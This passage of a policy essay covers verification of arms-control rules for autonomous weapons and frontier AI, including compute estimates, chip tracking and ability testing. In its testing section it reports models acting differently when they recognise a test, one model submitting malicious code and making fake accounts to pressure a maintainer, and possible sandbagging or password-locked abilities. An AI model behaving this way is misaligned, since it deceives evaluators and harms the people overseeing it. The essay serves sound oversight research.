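Coe and Vaynman estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but three settings can't show how often fear of exposure mattered more than other causes, such as a government's wish to win a war. The Iraqi case is the most persuasive because captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

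Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a state complied. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq. The factory sensor worked because the two missiles differed physically, but no sensor at a factory gate could detect an autonomous mode that technicians load later.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

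*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling its military ones. It classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

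| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements, some checked only by satellites and other intelligence | Warships, tanks and combat aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

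They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which fall in this cell, failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Americans said it wasn't one but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing the necessary information could create an unacceptable risk.

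Only five of the 24 technologies fall in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, is the subject of an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe also made the classifications themselves, and they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Even so, the space case fits their explanation well. The superpowers signed an agreement on missiles in June 1979 while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, so the state of their relations can't fully explain why those talks failed.

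Drones are in the dead zone because many military models look like civilian ones. A rule on autonomy adds another difficulty, because inspectors would have to distinguish between two military uses. Even if every armed drone were marked as armed, the marking wouldn't show whether a person or software chooses its targets. Vaynman and Volpe didn't classify autonomy separately, but they expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, since any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code.

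Some autonomous weapons, such as Phalanx, SMArt 155 and Harpy, are specialized products with no civilian versions. States could list these weapons by name and count them, much as they have counted missiles. Attack drones with machine vision are harder to check, and they are also the cheapest to build in large numbers.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities, which reverses the usual advice. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

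### Bombers that had to look harmless

American and Soviet negotiators dealt with a similar problem by requiring a visible difference. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) set a combined ceiling on missile launchers and heavy bombers. Some Soviet aircraft of a heavy bomber type served as tankers, and these could be left out of the count only if they had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that they could not do a heavy bomber's job. Removing the means of dropping bombs might have been enough, but repainting the aircraft would not. The other side had to be able to verify the difference with satellites and other intelligence, so no inspector needed to board the aircraft.

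The Soviet Union promised to modify 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so that deadline never took effect. The negotiators also exempted by name the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting relative of a Soviet bomber, in its configuration at the time.

An equivalent for autonomy would be a visible feature showing that a drone can't select a target. Designers could leave out any processor powerful enough to recognize images, but nobody could see this from outside, and the drone might need the processor to navigate when an enemy jams its signals. They could instead build a firing circuit that works only on a coded signal from a pilot. An inspector could examine the circuit, but a mechanic could bypass it with a piece of wire. Turning a tanker back into a bomber would take much longer and might show up in satellite images. The circuit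 would also stop a drone from completing an attack after losing its link, and one of the main reasons armies want machine vision is to let drones do that.

SALT II also treated observed tests as proof of capability. If a cruise missile flew more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as capable of doing so. States could similarly agree that if one drone has selected a target by itself, every drone of that type counts as autonomous. They would then not need to read the drones' software. But a missile flight of 600 kilometres is hard to hide, whereas a drone trial in a field looks the same whether a pilot or a program picks the target. The rule would also cover thousands of identical drones that pilots control throughout.

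The SALT II approach works better for limits on time and area, which the ICRC has proposed for autonomous weapons. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel. Fuel or battery capacity also limits how long a munition can search for a target. SMArt's submunitions can't search for hours, whatever their software, but Harpy can. States could put stricter rules on any munition that can stay in the air for more than, say, 30 minutes, and an inspector could check its maximum flight time without seeing any code. The rule would address Brazil's worry about a munition that finds its target hours after someone chose it. But it would also cover munitions that a pilot controls throughout the flight. Israel would probably oppose the rule.

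### Recording each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose to check use after the fact. Their treaty would require a person to select every target and order every attack, with an exception for defensive guns such as Phalanx. Altmann's 2024 article updates the method:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given, along with the names of the operator and commander.
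2. Software converts this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A tamper-proof "glass box" at the station, so called because its workings are open to inspection, stores the hash and the time. A second box on the drone stores the same code and the time of firing.
4. Inspectors from an international organization collect the codes, while the army keeps the records.
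5. Some months later, the inspectors ask for the records of certain attacks, which they choose at random or because they have suspicions. They compute the hashes again and compare them.

If the drone fired before the station recorded a command, no operator at that station ordered the attack. The method also solves much of the problem of exposure, because the inspectors see tactical information only after it is out of date.

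A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record later. The record would still be genuine if an operator approved every target the software proposed without looking at it. It could show that each approval took one second, which would be useful evidence, but the treaty would have to specify how much attention is enough.

An army could also keep a second fleet without glass boxes. Investigators would find a destroyed vehicle but no matching code, and would first have to establish whose drone was involved. Altmann expects glass boxes to add negligible cost, which is plausible for large aircraft but less so for the cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine have built by the million.

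Jamming causes the most serious difficulty. For drones that destroy themselves in an attack, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station just before impact, but a drone can't do this if the enemy has jammed the link. The station's record would then show which truck the pilot marked, but not what the drone hit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which a drone keeps its own records while out of contact and returns them when it reconnects, which wouldn't work for a drone that destroys itself first. Altmann acknowledges that such weapons need separate rules, and that ways of cheating need systematic study.

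In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann treat the records as one layer of a larger system that includes routine inspections and national intelligence. They argue that the combination would make cheating too risky given its uncertain benefits. That may be right for a program large enough to alter the balance of power, since many people would have to know about it, but a single unit that changes a setting during a battle would be much harder to catch.

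The proposal also fits the Geneva text poorly, because that text doesn't require a person to select each target. In a typical Harpy attack, no operator gives a command to strike a particular radar, so the operator's record can't show that anyone chose it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari explains that officers can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. No one can confirm until later that an object detected by a sensor is a rocket launcher and not an ice-cream van. A weapon that selects its own targets has to confirm this itself, so inspectors would need its log as well as the operator's record.

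Records could still help to check limits on area and duration. Before launch, the army would seal a file stating where the weapon may search, for how long and for what. If the file allowed two hours over a particular valley and the wreckage turned up 30 kilometres away, the violation would be fairly clear without access to the software. But the ICRC's proposal lets each commander set the numbers, so inspectors would be comparing an army's conduct with its own orders, and a commander who set broad limits would rarely exceed them.

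### Investigating incidents

Without sealed records, investigators must rely on what they can observe. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, and for groups of drones too large for the available operators to control. Neither sign is conclusive, because drones can also follow a preprogrammed route. Wreckage may contain flight logs and video, but military drones often encrypt their data and some self-destruct.

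Evidence that a drone can attack autonomously doesn't establish that it did so in a particular case, as a dispute over Libya shows. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could use the technology.

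Investigators don't always need to know whether a person or a machine chose the target. If a drone destroys a bus full of civilians, they can still ask whether the attack was indiscriminate or the precautions inadequate under the existing laws of war. These laws give states some protection against the worst results of autonomy. But applying them can't show whether an army is obeying a separate rule on human control, especially when its attacks hit only soldiers.

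The Geneva talks have moved away from outside verification. One delegation in the group's final session called for new legal reviews when a state substantially modifies a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Such reviews would suit weapons whose software changes often, but the state's own lawyers would conduct them. The final report also dropped the requirement that weapons be traceable and explainable, which would have encouraged states to keep the records that investigators need.

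The drafters could add verification in 2027 and 2028, but an international inspectorate would need the consent of Russia, which objected even to requiring states to investigate themselves. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also rejected the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's final report.

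## Checking a rule on frontier AI

A soldier can load new software onto a drone in minutes, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, megawatts of electricity and weeks of running time. Inspectors can therefore measure something physical if a rule limits training compute. They have much less evidence to check if the rule concerns what a model can do or what people use it for.

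Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all depend on companies to report their own training compute. Self-reporting can work within a country, where a regulator can demand documents and fine a company that lied, but one government can't do that to another.

### From chips and days to a total

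Inspectors can estimate training compute without seeing the model:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a fraction of its peak speed. It is well below 100 per cent in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 90 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is:

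10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This total is about three times the EU's threshold and a third of California's. If the owner claimed a utilisation of only 10 per cent, the total would be 7.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, and inspectors would need other evidence to reject the claim. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation, because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

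Inspectors could compare the total with the number of operations needed to train the model the owner declares. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of what these chips could have done. The owner might have used the rest for failed experiments, answering customers' questions, or training a second model that it didn't declare.

The table lists evidence that could reduce these doubts. The estimate for monitoring entrances comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the other estimates come from Ansari.

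| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Usable now | They don't cover a state's own data centres |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips are running | Usable now for rough estimates | It can't distinguish training from a climate simulation |
| Software that classifies work from power and network data | Whether the chips are probably training a model | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against owners who disguise training |
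| Joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | It misses chips kept elsewhere |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chips | How many operations each chip performs | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more to spread | No working prototype exists |

Electricity use can help inspectors check the number of chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so the 90-day run would use roughly 22 million kilowatt-hours. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a mixture of old and new chips makes a data centre harder to check. If inspectors assumed that a hall held H100s when its chips did twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, they would estimate half the true amount of computation. Ansari also found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

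Classifying software has recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but that figure overstates how reliable its flags would be when training runs are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 jobs in a data centre are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could check all 60, but a flag alone would not prove that a job was a training run.

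Counters on the chips would provide the most direct evidence. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. One proposal would add thousands of tiny security circuits, each tracking a licensed allowance of computation, that together take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. On Ansari's timeline, secure counters would take between five and a half and eight years to become widespread. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years.

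The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors restrict the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. Slow connections between groups would therefore permit a chatbot service but hinder large-scale training. The restriction works less well for the later stages of training, in which a model writes many answers and learns from the best ones, because writing those answers looks much like serving customers.

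Estimates of cost are much vaguer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selects checks that governments could introduce within about a year, but it assesses their cost only qualitatively.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

All of these checks apply to data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain feasible even under low compute thresholds. Only a few companies can make the parts for advanced chips, and if inspectors can't tell what a declared data centre is doing, its power can be cut. The study covers only technical feasibility, and a government would also have to agree in advance that foreigners could have its data centres switched off.

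Finding hidden chips gets harder as the threshold falls. Epoch AI searched public sources for large sites and located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters like the one in the example.

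Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and may miss smaller ones. The next table shows how long clusters at or below that size would need to reach three proposed or existing thresholds, again assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 (MIRI draft) | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, about 10 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
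| 1,000 chips, about 1 megawatt | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 chips, about 0.1 megawatts | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would be fairly easy to verify, because a violator would have to hide a large cluster for most of a year. The same cluster could break MIRI's ban in a few days. The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to check, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as thresholds fall and more actors can cross them. A state could also spread one training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the growing success of such decentralized training as a problem for inspectors.

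More thorough inspections expose more information. Counting chips reveals a country's computing capacity, which its rivals may already know roughly. Rerunning part of a training job to confirm what it was would reveal the code and data. Such material is sensitive even between friendly organizations. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A foreign inspectorate could expect to receive less information than METR did. Cryptographic proofs might one day confirm what a chip computed without revealing it, but Ansari ranks them among the least mature methods.

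### Why passing an ability test proves little

To apply an ability threshold, testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They give the model tools and time, and count how many tasks it completes. They also try to remove anything that might hide an ability. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*.

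A model that completes the tasks has the ability, but a model that fails them may have it too. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 2 per cent of its attempts. Testers who let it try ten times have an 18 per cent chance of seeing a success, and testers who let it try 200 times have a 98 per cent chance. Better instructions and software tools can also raise the success rate. Testers with a small budget might therefore clear a model that a government with a large data centre could use to do what the treaty forbids. That government would also have no reason to help the testers improve its model's results.

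Tests can also be too easy to measure the limits of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to judge that the model was a normal step forward. An inspector of a hostile state's model would have to do without such information from the developer.

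A pass applies only to the version of the model that was tested. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous material from the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, but might not survive fine-tuning. A state could submit a model trained this way, pass the test, and then restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, perhaps with far less computation than the original training.

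Models may also notice that they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, in none.

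Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the newer Anthropic models' large apparent improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test. The newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to mention in their reasoning that someone might be testing their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it so often concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

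A small experiment measured the effect more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line stated that the exercise measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped some choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

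These studies concern how models behave, and they don't show a model hiding what it can do. Still, a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test might also perform worse on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that a model has stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A government could hide a model's abilities by training it to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password.

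Two reviews of that report show how hard it is to settle such questions even when the developer cooperates. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR, which had far more access for its own review, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later. It too judged the risk low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If friendly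 experts with private data can say only that crossing a threshold is "plausible", rival governments are unlikely to agree on whether one of them has broken a treaty.

Testing a model's abilities exposes different secrets from counting chips. Testers need the model without its safety filters, which is also the version most useful to an attacker. They also have to keep their test tasks secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail them. When AISI and Anthropic investigated the July incident, they let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. Outside assessment is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but all four are American companies that volunteered.

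### One file, many uses

A trained model is a file of numbers, and an inspector could examine all of them without learning whether the owner uses the model to summarize contracts or rank targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors have no comparable instrument for AI.

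Suppose a treaty banned any military use of a particular model. If an army used the model over the internet, the company's logs could show which account sent the requests and when. In the headquarters case, they might show officers uploading aerial pictures and receiving a ranked list of targets. Together with the army's own records, they could also show how long an officer took to approve each target. But an army would probably run its own copy of the model on a classified network and keep the logs itself, if it kept any. Sealed records like those Altmann proposes for drones would make the logs harder to falsify, but only on computers the army had declared.

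A rule that names a specific model is also hard to check. Inspectors could compute a hash of the model's file, a short code like the one in Altmann's scheme, but even a lightly fine-tuned copy would produce a different hash. They could instead check whether two files are closely similar, but they would need access to both. A smaller model distilled from the named one might share none of its parameters, and negotiators would have to specify in the treaty whether the rule covers it.

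A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is narrower, and inspecting facilities could establish more about compliance. Inspectors might confirm that a launch requires two officers to act by hand and that no connection carries an AI system's output to the launch equipment. That would be good evidence, but only about one command post on one day. No nuclear power is likely to allow the visit, because an enemy could learn from it how to block or fake a launch order. The Lima commitment also covers only the launch decision itself, so an AI warning system in the next room would not breach it.

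### The three kinds of rule compared

| | Compute threshold | Ability threshold | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors measure | Chips, electricity and running time | Scores on test tasks | Logs, connections and procedures |
| Violations they could miss | Training on hidden or scattered chips | Abilities that testers failed to bring out, or that fine-tuning later restored | Any use on an undeclared or classified system |
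| False alarms | Climate simulations, or customer service that looks like training | Models that do well on the tasks but couldn't cause the real harm | Harmless work for a defence ministry, such as payroll |
| How fast it goes out of date | Within a year or two, as training becomes more efficient | With each new model, and for a given model with each adjustment | The wording can last for decades, but a visit shows only what is happening that day |
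| Intrusiveness | Low for electricity and chip counts, high for training code | High, because testers need the model without its filters | Very high, because the evidence is on military networks |

The first column omits distillation and heavy computation at run time because neither violates a rule on training compute. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least closely connected to harm. A rule on use can specify the exact harm, but inspectors may never see evidence of a violation.

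### A purpose rule with a measurable trigger

A treaty could combine the two by banning certain purposes and using compute only to decide where inspectors look, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its Schedules. No government has proposed such an agreement for AI, but one could work roughly as follows:

1. Members may not use AI for certain purposes, such as designing biological weapons, whatever the size of the model.
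2. They declare every cluster above a set number of chips and every training run above a compute threshold.
3. Inspectors compare the declared work with what the chips could have done.
4. If the difference is large, they may ask for an explanation, test the model or visit the site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI company that might raise suspicion at the third step by claiming to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The amount doesn't fit the stated purpose, like the 300 tonnes of thiodiglycol at the ink factory.

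The main advantage is that a badly chosen threshold does less damage. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its owner has to undergo an inspection. A dangerous model below it is still illegal if its owner uses it for a banned purpose. Members could lower the threshold as training became more efficient without renegotiating the ban. A country with few chips would also have less reason to fear that the treaty would make its rivals' lead permanent, because large training runs would remain lawful.

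One objection is that the inspection trigger would become the real limit, because inspectors would rarely look below it. Distillation can produce a capable model that falls far below the trigger. The chemical treaty addresses this problem with challenge inspections, which no member has ever requested. AI inspectors would need another way to identify suspected violations, such as the whistleblowers and intelligence that many verification proposals include.

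A more serious problem is that a model's use can change after inspection. Inspectors might confirm in March that a company had trained a model for banks, and an army might copy it in April. The trigger would therefore work best against projects that need a lot of computation for the banned purpose itself, and would do little against misuse of an existing general-purpose model.

Secrecy limits the fourth step. One data centre may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency, and its owner would refuse to let inspectors read everything its chips are doing. Inspectors could instead examine the building's design during construction to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and cameras could watch the racks without recording the data being processed. These checks show how much computation took place, but a state could still lie about what the computation was for.

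The ban itself would need an agreed list of forbidden purposes. States already have one for chemical and biological weapons, because the conventions on them forbid developing such weapons by any method, including with AI. A trigger for inspecting data centres could support those bans without a new argument over which purposes are legitimate. States have no such agreement on using AI to find and rank targets, so a hybrid treaty that covered military AI would probably exempt from inspection the models that military headquarters use for this.
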